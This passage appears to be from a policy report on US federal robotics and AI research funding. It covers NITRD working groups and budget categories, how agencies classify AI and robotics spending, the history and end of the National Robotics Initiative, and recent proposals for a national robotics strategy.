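The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the meetings change nothing. A program manager who drops a topic after hearing that the Navy already funds it has no particular reason to write this down, let alone publish it. An agency defending its budget before Congress may also prefer to present a good idea from the meetings as its own.

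The 2024 report promised examples of the "significant impact" of coordination, but it gives only project names and lists of participants. NITRD had been running for more than 30 years by then, so one would expect it to have recorded a few cases in which an agency changed its plans because of something it learned from another. I'd guess that the meetings do change some decisions, mostly small ones such as the wording of a call for proposals or the choice of a reviewer, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

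### Which groups still meet in late 2026

NITRD listed ten working groups in January 2025, and all ten had co-chairs in March. The robotics group's page was still online in September 2025 and listed three co-chairs (NITRD). By late November 2026, the AI group was the only working group NITRD listed, and the list no longer included any fast-track committees or communities of practice.

The latest annual report, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), is consistent with this picture but is weaker evidence for it than it might seem. The previous report had a chapter on the working groups, with priorities and coordination activities for each. The new report omits that chapter and describes the 12 budget categories and the agencies that report spending in them, followed by the budget tables. Its main text is also less than half as long.

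In December 2024, before the change of administration, PCAST wrote that the National Coordination Office intended to shorten the report and move its detailed lists of programs into an online inventory. The missing lists are therefore poor evidence that the work has stopped. But PCAST also wrote that the shorter report was supposed to focus more on coordination activities, and the material removed is largely about those activities. The website's menu did not include a program inventory in November 2026.

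The website is stronger evidence because someone removed nine groups from it, and a neglected website usually keeps old groups listed. The site could still be out of date, since its news page had nothing newer than June 2025 when it was archived in July 2026. In January 2025, NITRD wrote at the top of the page that it coordinated "primarily" through working groups and communities of practice. In the new version, NITRD states that agencies coordinate by budget category, but it doesn't explain how they do so when 11 of the 12 categories have no listed group.

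Most of the groups, including the robotics group, therefore probably closed or stopped meeting under NITRD's name between March 2025 and November 2026. The robotics group probably did so after September 2025. NITRD does not appear to have announced this, and some groups may still meet without a public listing. The AI group is the only one with good evidence that it still exists. That evidence is a page listing four current co-chairs, as NITRD has published no record of a recent meeting.

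If a working group ended, program managers who already know each other could keep talking. Coordination would weaken gradually as they changed jobs, because their successors would have no monthly meeting for meeting their counterparts at other agencies.

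## How agencies count their AI and robotics spending

NITRD's website no longer lists most of the working groups, but agencies still report their spending to the program under 12 budget categories. By this count, the government spent $500.2 million on robotics research, about $3.9 billion on AI research, and $11.2 billion on all computing research in fiscal 2024. The figures can be used to compare agencies, but they depend a good deal on what each agency chooses to count.

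### The annual data call

The count has five main steps, beginning with the data call, in which the coordination office asks the agencies for their figures.

1. Each agency decides which of its research belongs to NITRD at all.
2. The agency assigns each project to one budget category. NITRD tells agencies to pick the category that is "most specific to that activity".
3. For each category, the agency gives three amounts: the actual figure for a past year, an estimate for the following year, and the President's request for the year after that.
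4. The agency also works out how much of its spending in the other 11 categories involves AI.
5. The coordination office adds up the amounts, member agencies review the report, and it goes to Congress.

"Actual" refers to an agency's final budget authority for the year, which the agency may pay out years later. The estimates are based on appropriations that Congress has enacted.

### The 12 budget categories

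The table below shortens the official names and lists the categories by size. The descriptions follow NITRD's definitions. The amounts, in millions of dollars, come from the annual report that the National Science and Technology Council published in May 2026.

| Budget category | What it covers | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | AI methods, data sets, testing and security | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
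| Large-scale data | Collecting, managing and analyzing large data sets | 1,937.0 | 1,866.4 | 1,073.4 |
| Supercomputing infrastructure | Supercomputers and the software that scientists run on them | 1,897.4 | 1,894.1 | 1,429.8 |
| Electronics | Design and testing of chips | 888.3 | 905.5 | 1,071.3 |
| Communication networks | Wireless, optical and quantum networks | 877.0 | 1,224.0 | 572.2 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | Protection of systems and personal data | 745.9 | 833.8 | 502.9 |
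| Human interaction | How people work with computers, and with each other through them | 700.3 | 715.4 | 367.0 |
| Supercomputing research | New kinds of computer and ways to program them | 548.8 | 488.3 | 282.0 |
| Robotics | Robots and physical autonomous systems | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |
| Software quality | Cheaper, more reliable and more secure software | 356.9 | 338.1 | 178.3 |
| Education and workforce | Computing in education, and training for computing jobs | 313.5 | 327.9 | 151.0 |
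| Networked physical systems | Cyber-physical systems and the Internet of Things | 215.9 | 252.2 | 91.5 |
| Total | | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |

Robotics, officially the Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems category, made up 4.5 percent of the total in 2024. Electronics is the only category where the President's request for 2026 is higher than the 2025 estimate, and the increase comes from DARPA.

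Some of this money pays for things few people would call research. The infrastructure category includes buying and running supercomputers, and the Department of Energy alone reported $754.7 million in that category for 2024, about 50% more than all agencies together reported for robotics.

### One surgical robot, four possible categories

NITRD gives agencies examples of how to separate AI from other subjects. A general method for machine vision belongs under AI, but a robot that uses machine vision belongs under robotics. An autonomous system that exists only as software also belongs under AI.

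NITRD gives no such examples for separating robotics from human interaction or from networked physical systems, and the definitions overlap. The robotics definition includes both "safe human-robot interaction" and "distributed and networked robotics".

Take an invented example. NIH gives a university $1 million a year for a robot that holds tissue aside during an operation. The robot recognizes tissue in camera images, follows the surgeon's spoken instructions, and exchanges data with other machines in the operating room. NIH estimates that AI makes up 40 percent of the work. Depending on the project's main aim, the grant could affect the totals in four ways:

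| Main aim | Budget category | Added to robotics | Added to all AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better surgical robot | Robotics | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Find a general way to recognize tissue in images | AI | Nothing | $1 million |
| Learn how surgeons and machines can best share control | Human interaction | Nothing | $400,000 |
| Keep all the machines in the room working together reliably | Networked physical systems | Nothing | $400,000 |

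The total for computing research goes up by $1 million in every case. As described, the grant belongs under robotics because the team is building a robot. But a slightly different emphasis in the proposal could remove it from the robotics figures entirely, even if the university built the same machine. The robotics figures therefore don't measure how much the government spends on surgical robots or any other kind of robot.

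### Why AI has two sets of figures

Agencies report some AI research in all 11 of the other categories, so the AI category misses a lot of it. A 2019 executive order called for a standard way of counting federal AI research. In response, according to NITRD, the program created the AI category and began asking agencies about AI work that they reported elsewhere. It calls the first amount "core AI" and the second the "AI crosscut". In millions of dollars, they add up like this:

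| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category (core AI) | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI share of the other 11 categories (AI crosscut) | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| All AI research | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

This method doesn't count any money twice. If the surgical robot is listed under robotics, its $1 million counts once toward the total for computing research. The $400,000 AI share appears in a separate table that NITRD uses only to calculate the AI total.

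Adding the AI total to the robotics total still counts some spending twice. For 2024, the AI total is $3,911.3 million and the robotics total is $500.2 million, but $50.4 million is in both, so combined spending is $4,361.1 million.

The reported AI shares of robotics spending are much less reliable than the arithmetic. For 2024, NSF counted exactly half of its robotics spending as AI, and NIH counted 47 percent. The Department of Defense counted less than 1 percent, or $2.8 million out of $346.9 million, and NASA counted none. The agencies probably differ on what to count as AI, since it's hard to believe that military and space robots involve so little of it. NITRD's published guidance contains no method for calculating the share.

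Agencies also differed in the first AI count, published in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019). NSF treated its entire $43.8 million robotics request as AI, while NIH treated none of its $241.9 million robotics request as AI. The count left out Defense and DARPA, whose AI figures were not public, so its total of $973.5 million can't be compared with recent totals.

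NIH seems to count a fixed percentage of its spending on large-scale data as AI. In the National Science and Technology Council's November 2024 report, the share was 30.5 percent in each of the three years covered. In the May 2026 report, it was 40.3 percent in each of three years. Both reports cover fiscal 2024, so the higher percentage alone added about $130 million to that year's AI total. NIH may have had good reasons to raise its estimate, but the increase doesn't mean it funded any new AI projects.

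### The robotics category by agency

The next table shows agencies' robotics spending, in millions of dollars, from the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 report. A dash means the agency gave no amount.

| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, except DARPA | 346.9 | 287.2 | 197.0 |
| NSF | 52.6 | 53.6 | 18.6 |
| Department of Energy, except its nuclear security agency | 26.1 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
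| NASA | 24.8 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| NIH | 23.1 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| NIST | 11.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| NIOSH | 5.5 | 5.6 | – |
| USDA | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Department of the Interior | 1.3 | – | 1.5 |
| Total | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |

Defense accounts for 67 to 71 percent of the category each year. Its real share is probably higher, since DARPA reports nothing under robotics, apparently because it counts its autonomy work under AI.

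The 2026 request was 35 percent lower than the 2025 estimate. Defense would have lost the most money, $90.2 million, and NSF would have lost 65 percent of its robotics funding. The President requested no computing research money for NIOSH, the workplace safety institute.

### What Congress did with the requests

Congress did not follow the 2026 request for NSF, which would have cut the agency's computing research by 57 percent, from $1,961.9 million to $836.4 million.

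No one seems to have published how much Congress provided for AI or robotics research in fiscal 2026. Appropriations laws don't use NITRD's categories, so the figures won't be available until agencies divide up their money and answer another data call. The May 2026 report gives only the requested amounts, which, according to a footnote, "do not necessarily reflect final spending".

If NSF's computing research funding shrank by the same 3 percent as its whole budget, it was about $1.9 billion, including about $52 million for robotics instead of the $18.6 million requested. Using this rough estimate for NSF would raise the 2026 total for all agencies from $7.8 billion to about $8.9 billion. The true total could be higher because this calculation leaves every other agency at the requested level. NIH is the most important of these, as the request would have cut its computing research by $1.2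 billion.

The estimate assumes that NSF treated computing like everything else. NSF could have protected AI and cut other fields more deeply, or the reverse.

NITRD's latest report stops at the fiscal 2026 request, so the President's fiscal 2027 proposals for AI and robotics research are not available by category. The agency totals suggest further proposed cuts, including one of 23 percent at NASA, but Congress had not agreed on full-year amounts for fiscal 2027 as of November 2026.

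### Do agencies usually receive more than the request?

The National Science and Technology Council gives two reasons why the 2026 request is lower than the 2025 estimates. Agencies are looking for savings, and actual and estimated spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields such as computing, because agencies end up funding more proposals that fit their priorities. If the second reason were the main one, actual spending would fall by less than the request implies.

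The second reason can be tested, because the National Science and Technology Council's November 2024 report contains the original request for fiscal 2025. In millions of dollars:

| Fiscal 2025 | Request | Later estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing research | 11,179.4 | 11,631.1 | +4.0% |
| All AI research | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 | +26.4% |
| Robotics category | 475.9 | 427.9 | −10.1% |

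The explanation fits AI but not robotics. For computing research as a whole, almost all of the increase comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies. Its entry was blank in the request and $416.4 million in the estimate, nearly all of it for wireless research. Without NTIA, the estimate for all computing research is 0.3 percent above the request.

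The estimate also includes $139.3 million in supplemental funds, provided outside the regular spending bills, for Defense and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Also excluding these funds puts the estimate slightly below the request. Half of the 12 categories went up and the rest went down.

Fiscal 2024 was similar. PCAST put that year's request at $10.91 billion, and the actual figure was 2.8 percent higher, mostly because of supplemental funds.

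Two years is a short period to judge from, but nothing in those years comes close to explaining the 33 percent drop in funding for all computing research. The main reason is that the President requested much less money. NSF and NIH account for 62 percent of the drop.

Even the increase for AI may partly reflect how agencies classify their research. NIH's AI figure for 2025 rose by $148 million between the request and the estimate, while its total for computing research fell by $80 million. At least some of that rise comes from NIH counting a higher percentage of its data research as AI.

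### Research on a technology and research that uses it

NIH reported $2,983.4 million for 2024, more than any other agency in the table, although Defense would rank first if its total included DARPA. NIH also accounted for 69 percent of the large-scale data category and about a third of all AI research. Someone who read only the totals might conclude that a medical agency is the country's main sponsor of new computing technology.

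PCAST thought this conclusion was probably wrong. Modern biology often depends on large data sets and powerful computers, so much of NIH's research uses computing without necessarily improving it. A study that searches a million patient records for early signs of dementia may count as data research even if it uses ten-year-old software. NIH's thorough keyword search also finds projects that another agency might overlook. PCAST suggested that many experts would name NSF, Energy and Defense as the agencies that develop new computing technology.

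The categories don't separate the two kinds of research, so PCAST recommended that agencies split each amount into four parts. The invented examples here apply the split to surgical robots.

| PCAST's proposed part | Example |
|---|---|
| Research on the technology | Developing a robotic gripper that can feel how firmly it is holding tissue |
| Research that uses the technology for the agency's mission | Using an existing surgical robot in a trial of a new cancer operation |
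| Investment in infrastructure | Buying surgical robots for a shared laboratory |
| Operating costs of infrastructure | Maintaining those robots and paying the technicians who run them |

With this split, NIH would probably remain a very large user of computing but rank lower as a developer of it. Congress could also see whether a cut to a category would slow development of the technology or the medical research that depends on it.

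The main objection is the extra work. A keyword search can find every grant that mentions machine learning, but it can't easily separate projects that improve the method from those that only use it. Someone would have to read the proposals, and many projects do both. For example, a team studying dementia might invent a new way to analyze brain scans because existing methods didn't work.

PCAST anticipated this objection and suggested that, if four parts were too much at first, agencies could report two, separating research that advances the technology from everything else. That would remove most of the confusion about NIH. Sorting the grants would also take less work now, since a language model could make a first pass through the summaries. The May 2026 report, the first since PCAST's review, still has a single amount for each agency in each category.

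### Comparing one year with another

The robotics total was about the same in fiscal 2018 ($506.5 million) and 2024 ($500.2 million), before adjusting for inflation, but the split among agencies changed greatly. NIH's portion fell from $265.1 million, more than half of the total, to $23.1 million, while Defense's rose from $125.6 million to $346.9 million.

The 2019 and 2026 reports don't explain NIH's drop. NIH probably moved projects to other categories, since its reported spending on large-scale data grew from $30.1 million to $1,328.4 million over the same period. The two robotics totals are not evidence that federal support for robotics stayed level.

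Figures for a single year can change just as much from one report to the next. USDA's robotics figure for fiscal 2024 was $22 million in the National Science and Technology Council's November 2024 report but $4 million in the May 2026 report. Its total for computing research that year fell from $214 million to $114 million, and its education figure fell from $71 million to $3 million, but its AI figure stayed at $102 million. A real cut would be unlikely to follow that pattern, so USDA probably changed what it counted. The Energy Department seems to have made a similar change. Between the two reports, its fiscal 2024 figure for supercomputing research fell by $358.5 million, and its figure for supercomputing infrastructure rose by $336.8 million.

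Comparisons over longer periods can also mix different types of figures. The series on NITRD's budget page uses estimates for fiscal 2000 to 2009, actual figures for 2010 to 2023, an estimate for 2024 and a request for 2025. A change after 2023 could therefore come from the switch from actual figures to an estimate and then a request.

### Errors, omissions and delays

The text and tables of the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 report don't always match. The text's list of agencies that report robotics spending leaves out USDA and NIOSH, though both report some, and includes the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has no robotics figure for any of the three years. The list for AI also includes an agency that reports no AI spending, NTIA, and leaves out one that does, the National Institute of Justice.

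The FDA figures contain a more serious discrepancy. The November 2024 report lists $47.5 million in supplemental AI funds for FDA in fiscal 2023 and $4.9 million in 2024, while the May 2026 report lists the same amounts for 2024 and 2025. One of the reports probably has the wrong years. If it is the newer one, the 2024 AI total is too high by more than $40 million.

Some spending is missing altogether. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, takes part in NITRD but has no row in the spending tables. The Department of Transportation has robotics activities but doesn't currently report its spending on them.

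The 2026 report also leaves out useful details from the previous one. In the November 2024 report, the National Science and Technology Council explained each change of more than $10 million in an agency's budget, and acknowledged that an "oversight" in data collection had distorted one of Defense's figures. The 2026 report has a single paragraph for all agencies. The 2024 report also included a table of funding for the National AI Research Institutes, with $118.5 million for fiscal 2023, $69 million for 2024 and a request for $72.3 million for 2025. The 2026 report refers readers to an NSF web page instead, although the law calls for regular reporting on investment in the institutes.

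The year's delay in publishing the report also affects its contents. The National Science and Technology Council presents the 2026 request as aligned with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the President had sent the request to Congress on May 2, two months before the plan came out. The report still uses estimates for fiscal 2025, although that year had ended seven months before publication.

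## The National Robotics Initiative: agencies funding research together

The National Robotics Initiative is the clearest case of coordination between agencies leading to robotics grants. NITRD's working groups have no money to award, and its budget categories record spending that agencies have decided on separately. Under the initiative, which ran from 2011 to 2022, researchers could apply to NSF and several mission agencies with a single proposal, and each agency paid for the projects it chose. NSF and its partners put more than $250 million into more than 300 projects this way, according to NSF's *NRI Sunset Announcement*, the 2022 letter ending the program.

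### From a roadmap to a joint call

Around 2007, researchers at a robotics conference in Atlanta began planning a national roadmap for their field. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computing researchers agree on priorities, supported the work. About 120 people from industry and universities wrote the roadmap, and by May 2009 they had presented it to government agencies and the robotics caucus in Congress. A later edition, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021), says that this "resulted in the creation" of the National Robotics Initiative.

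The roadmap's writers have an interest in crediting it with the initiative, but NSF's own account supports them. *National Robotics Initiative* (2015), an NSF call for proposals, described the roadmap as an assessment of the case for such an initiative and put the number of experts involved above 140. It also cited a Defense Department plan for unmanned vehicles and an international comparison of robotics research. The roadmap was probably not the only cause, since two years passed between the roadmap and the launch, and by then the Obama administration was promoting advanced manufacturing more generally.

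President Obama announced the initiative in June 2011. NSF, NASA, NIH and USDA issued the first call for proposals on June 28 and together expected to spend perhaps $40 million to $50 million in the first year, according to NSF's announcement, *NSF leads interagency collaboration to develop advanced robotics* (2011). The theme was "co-robots", robots that work beside people or cooperate with them. Older factory robots usually worked behind barriers because they were dangerous.

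This was a shrewd choice of theme. Foreign companies dominated the market for factory robots, but NSF believed that American companies led newer markets such as surgical and household robots. The theme also suited all four agencies, because robots that assist astronauts, help nurses or work on farms all have to operate safely around people.

More agencies took part in the discussions than paid for research. In *The Road to Cutting-Edge Robots*, a White House post on the 2013 edition of the roadmap, Kalil and Kumar counted nine funding agencies on the initiative's team, although only four had issued the call.

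### How one call served four agencies

The 2012 call, NSF's *National Robotics Initiative*, began with research themes that interested all four agencies, such as robots that use real-world data in real time and adapt to new situations as people and animals do. NASA, NIH and USDA then each added a section on their own needs. NSF would consider proposals on any topic in the call.

Suppose a university team wanted to build a robotic hand that could feel when a peach started to slip. The team is invented, but it would have had to follow these steps under the 2012 rules:

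1. Choose a project size. NSF and NASA would fund both small and large projects, but NIH and USDA would fund only small ones, with direct costs (costs before overhead) below $250,000 a year. The team would stay below that limit to keep USDA interested.
2. Decide whether to name an agency. If a program officer at USDA agreed, the team could end its summary with the line "Requested funding agency: USDA". Without that line, all four agencies would consider the proposal.
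3. Send in one application. It had to include a project description of up to 15 pages, a plan for managing data, and a plan for sharing software. The team could not have a very similar proposal under consideration elsewhere at any of the four agencies.
4. Go through review. NSF managed the review together with the other agencies. Reviewers judged the research, the sharing plan, and any robots that the team wanted to buy, for up to $200,000 each.
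5. Wait for the agencies to decide which of them, if any, would pay. The call left this choice to "the agencies, not the proposer".
6. Deal with the agency that paid. If this was USDA, the team might have to revise its proposal to meet USDA's requirements, and would then receive a USDA grant under USDA's rules.
7. Present the results to the other research teams and the agencies at joint meetings, once or twice a year. The team would also have to share its software as promised, because the sharing plan became a condition of the grant.

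The agencies therefore pooled their applications and much of the review, but not their money. One agency normally paid for each project, and no agency had to fund an application it didn't want. This coordinated the agencies less closely than a common fund would have, but much more closely than a monthly meeting, because they had to make decisions about the same set of proposals.

The procedure saved researchers from writing up to four applications and the agencies from running four competitions. It also let the agencies pass a good proposal to the one it suited best. If NSF thought the peach-picking hand was too close to a finished product, USDA could still fund it. Each agency could also see what the others were considering, which made duplication less likely.

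The call also helped fill gaps that no single agency had much reason to fill. It offered money for shared testbeds, where other researchers could try out their robots. The sharing rules required that other people be able to modify a team's software and continue developing it if the team stopped. NSF also encouraged teams to use a small number of common robot models, so that software written for one project would run on another team's robot.

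### Where the agencies still differed

Each agency kept its own rules on overhead, the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration, and this was one source of friction. In the 2015 call, USDA could pay overhead of at most 30 percent of the total grant, while NSF applied its usual rules. NASA and the Defense Department told applicants to ask a program officer.

In an invented example, a project has direct costs of $700,000 at a university with a normal overhead rate of 55 percent. For simplicity, the rate applies to all of those costs.

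| | Normal rate | USDA limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Overhead | $385,000 | $300,000 |
| Total grant | $1,085,000 | $1,000,000 |

The university would receive $85,000 less from USDA for the same research. It couldn't choose which agency would fund the work, so it couldn't be sure how much overhead it would get until the agencies decided.

USDA also changed its rules late. The 2015 call originally required applicants funded by USDA to contribute some of their own money, with some exceptions, but barred applicants from volunteering such contributions to the other agencies. USDA dropped its requirement on January 2, 2015, 12 days before the deadline.

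Differences over research topics mattered more. In 2012, NIH listed surgery first among its robotic applications. In the 2015 call, it said it would no longer review proposals on surgical robots or exoskeletons under the initiative, which it described as a further narrowing of its interests. NSF could still consider such a proposal if it fitted the common themes, but the project would have lost its most obvious sponsor.

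The sponsoring agencies also changed over time. The Department of Defense joined through DARPA in 2015 but was no longer a sponsor in 2021. NASA, one of the founders, must have dropped out, because NSF's 2019 call, *National Robotics Initiative 2.0*, listed it as a new partner for only one class of project. NIH was similarly listed as an addition in 2021. Agencies could leave easily because each paid only for its own projects.

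### More partners, less money

The initiative kept its original theme for several years. The second version, NRI-2.0, focused on "ubiquitous collaborative robots", or robots that work with people in many parts of everyday life. It put more emphasis on scale and on making it easier for newcomers to enter robotics research. The sponsors of NSF's 2020 call, *National Robotics Initiative 2.0*, included USDA, NASA and NIOSH.

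The third and last version began in 2021 with NSF's *National Robotics Initiative 3.0*. It shifted the emphasis to integration, or making the parts of a robot work together as one system. For example, a slip sensor may work well on a laboratory bench but respond too slowly on a moving arm in an orchard. Proposals no longer had to involve robots collaborating with people. NSF told researchers with more basic robotics projects to apply to its other programs.

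| | 2015 call | 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | Robots that work beside people | Integration of robotic technologies |
| Sponsors | NSF, NASA, NIH, USDA, Defense | NSF, NASA, NIH, USDA, NIOSH, Transportation |
| Expected awards per year | 25 to 70 | 15 to 30 |
| Expected funding per year | $30 million to $50 million | $12.5 million to $14.1 million |

Between the two calls, the number of sponsors rose from five to six, but expected funding fell by about two-thirds, measured from the midpoint of each range. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of a joint program's funding.

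The actual totals were also lower than the early announcements suggested. NSF counted 12 years of funding, so $250 million averages about $21 million a year, roughly half the low end of what the four founders hoped to spend in the first year. The 300 projects average about 25 a year, the bottom of the range in the 2015 call. Both totals are minimums, but the true figures would have to be much higher to match the early hopes.

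The initiative was also small compared with federal robotics research as a whole. Under the 2021 call, the sponsors expected to spend less than 3 percent as much each year as agencies reported to NITRD for robotics in fiscal 2018. Even at the program's end, then, agencies made nearly all their robotics funding decisions outside it.

### What did the initiative achieve?

There doesn't seem to be a published independent evaluation of the initiative. In its closing letter, NSF wrote that the initiative had "transformed the state of the art of robotics" and created a thriving research community. It gave no method for judging either claim and named none of the 300 projects. The amount spent and the number of grants don't measure what the program achieved.

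Earlier accounts have the same weakness. Kalil and Kumar wrote in the program's second year that it was already advancing robots to help factory workers, astronauts, medical staff and farmers. Most projects had probably had little time to produce more than early results by then, so the account is better evidence of the projects' aims than of their achievements.

According to the Computing Research Association's *The CCC Releases Mid-cycle Update to the US National Robotics Roadmap* (2023), the United States was among the top five buyers of manufacturing robots when the initiative began, and China was outside the top ten. By 2022, China was first and the United States was seventh. These rankings are not a fair test of the initiative, which mostly paid for university research and didn't buy robots for factories. The ranking may also depend on the measure, since a 2026 article by a robotics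 society puts the United States third.

It is hard to tell whether the initiative increased robotics research at all, because NIH or USDA could have counted a grant toward the initiative that it would have made anyway. An evaluator could check by comparing each agency's robotics grants before and after it joined, including grants outside the initiative. Comparing teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one would help show what the money achieved. An evaluator couldn't answer either question from NITRD's budget categories, partly because agencies have changed what they count as robotics.

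The record shows that agencies in the National Robotics Initiative made funding decisions through a shared process, which no one has documented for NITRD's working groups. It is unclear from the record whether the agencies spent more on robotics or chose better projects than they would have on their own.

### The end of the joint calls

The 2021 call for proposals set a deadline every February, but researchers had only one more chance to apply, in February 2022, before NSF ended the program that May.

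NSF's explanation was mostly administrative. It had recently created a program called Foundational Research in Robotics, which two of its directorates ran together, and wanted this to be the "single home" for basic robotics research at NSF. The new program would also accept the topics that the National Robotics Initiative had covered. This explanation is plausible, since researchers previously had to work out which NSF program their project belonged in.

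It may not be the whole reason. The fall in expected funding suggests that NSF, its partners or both had become less committed, though NSF did not mention money. The Computing Research Association wrote that federal emphasis had shifted toward a national AI program. The joint program also depended heavily on NSF, so when NSF reorganized its own robotics grants, the other five sponsors lost their shared call for proposals.

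The Computing Research Association, whose consortium had supported the roadmaps, complained mainly that the end of the initiative left no multi-agency program focused on robotics, and that the replacement funded only robot systems that were complex in both their computing and their physical design. A team that wanted to improve only the slip sensor in a robotic hand, rather than develop the whole hand, might not qualify. The association speaks for researchers who want grants, so its general call for more money is unsurprising, but these are specific complaints about the program's design.

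NSF had promised that the new program would continue to work with other agencies and would "strategically expand" to new ones. There is little evidence that it has. Government program managers and researchers from both programs met for a conference near Washington in May 2023, according to CPS-VO's *2023 NSF Foundational Research in Robotics*, but a meeting is much weaker evidence of cooperation than a joint call for proposals would be.

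The first clear sign of renewed joint funding came in April 2024, almost two years after the initiative ended, when NSF's *Joint National Science Foundation and United States Department of Agriculture* (2024) invited proposals on agricultural robots of interest to both agencies. NSF was still advertising the opportunity on its program page after July 2025. So at least one mission agency was still prepared to fund robotics with NSF, though USDA had been one of the initiative's four original partners. It is unclear how many grants resulted.

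Meetings of NITRD's robotics working group may have helped NSF and USDA agree on the new invitation. Officials from the two agencies led the group around that time, and the NSF co-chair, Juan Wachs, had also been a contact for the 2021 call. But the agencies had already been funding robotics together for a decade, and their staff could easily have arranged the invitation without the group.

### Calls for a national robotics strategy

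As of 2026, the United States has no national robotics strategy. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, a July 2026 article from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, attributes the problem less to a shortage of federal money than to the division of that money among agencies with different tasks. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* makes a similar criticism and adds that the country has no dedicated investment plan.

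Researchers updated the 2009 roadmap in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. More than 150 researchers contributed to the 2016 edition, according to I-Connect007's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education*, and 79 people took part in workshops for the 2020 edition. The White House expected the 2013 edition to help broaden the National Robotics Initiative. But none of the updates appears to have led to a new program of that kind, which suggests that even a good roadmap needs agencies ready to fund what it recommends.

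In 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, proposed new standards, tax incentives for companies that adopt robots, training for workers, and a federal robotics office to coordinate the government's work. The office would have a task similar to NITRD's, and would probably face the same limits as NITRD's coordination office unless Congress also gave it money or authority over agencies.

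The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published a strategy in the same year that combined wider use of industrial robots with tighter restrictions on Chinese technology. It then set up a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which is a private body despite its name. In its preliminary report, released on October 13, 2026, the commission found that the United States leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in "physical AI", or AI in machines that act in the physical world (Special Competitive Studies Project, *SCSP National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing Releases Preliminary Report*, 2026).

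The commission's members include people from Boston Dynamics, which makes robots, and Nvidia, which makes chips for them. Such companies could benefit from the policies under discussion, though their staff also know a lot about why factories do or don't buy robots. The industry and security plans emphasize manufacturing and adoption much more than the National Robotics Initiative did, and a government could carry out much of what they propose without funding more university research.

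Congress is considering two bipartisan bills to create a national commission on robotics. Four House members relaunched the robotics caucus in 2025. Two of its co-chairs, Jay Obernolte and Bob Latta, joined Jennifer McClellan in introducing the National Commission on Robotics Act on February 3, 2026. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7334* (2026), went to four committees, including the science committee. Senators Dave McCormick, John Hickenlooper and Todd Young introduced a companion bill on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026).

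The commission would have 18 robotics experts, appointed by the President and congressional leaders of both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jennifer McClellan (2026). The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) would require the commission to be set up within 30 days of the bill becoming law. The Commerce Department would support its work, and federal agencies would have to provide analysis and briefings, FedScoop reported. This information would be useful because there seems to be no complete public account of what agencies fund in robotics.

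But the commission would be temporary and could only make recommendations. It would not restore the joint calls or give any agency more money for robots. Neither bill seems to have become law by late November 2026, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Controls on imported robots

The government has meanwhile used trade and security powers to act on robots more directly. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made humanoid robots, robot dogs and other advanced robotic devices to its list of equipment that poses a security risk, according to Miller (2026) in *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*. The ban covers only new models that need FCC approval, but its definition is broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Is Banning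 Foreign Robots* (2026). The FCC thus turned the findings of an interagency group convened by the White House into a binding rule. On October 28, President Trump also declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, and ordered trade talks, according to Stan (2026) in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. The order set no tariffs, but the President could impose them if the talks fail. His negotiators have 180 days, until late April 2027, to report on their progress.

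## Robotics research at NASA, USDA and NIH

NASA, USDA and NIH helped launch the National Robotics Initiative. Since it ended, they have funded robotics mostly through their own programs. Their robots share many technical problems, such as finding an object by camera and handling it without damage, but the agencies select, fund and evaluate research quite differently.

| | NASA | USDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
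| Main need | Exploration, and repairs in orbit | Cheaper harvesting and sorting of crops | Surgery, rehabilitation and assistive devices |
| Who pays | Science offices for rovers, technology offices for robots in orbit | National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) and Agricultural Research Service (ARS) | Separate institutes, each with its own field of health |
| Who does the research | Mostly NASA's own centers, and companies under contract | Universities and government scientists, often together | Mostly universities, hospitals and small companies with grants |
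| Current example | A rover prototype for long drives | A two-armed apple harvester | Robotic tools for eye surgery |

### NASA: robots far from their operators

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometers from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel between them. If a driver on Earth saw a boulder in a rover's camera picture and immediately sent a command to stop, the command would arrive about 25 minutes after the picture was taken. For this reason, according to NASA, people have planned rover routes in advance for the past 28 years. They study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, where the rover takes up its next instructions.

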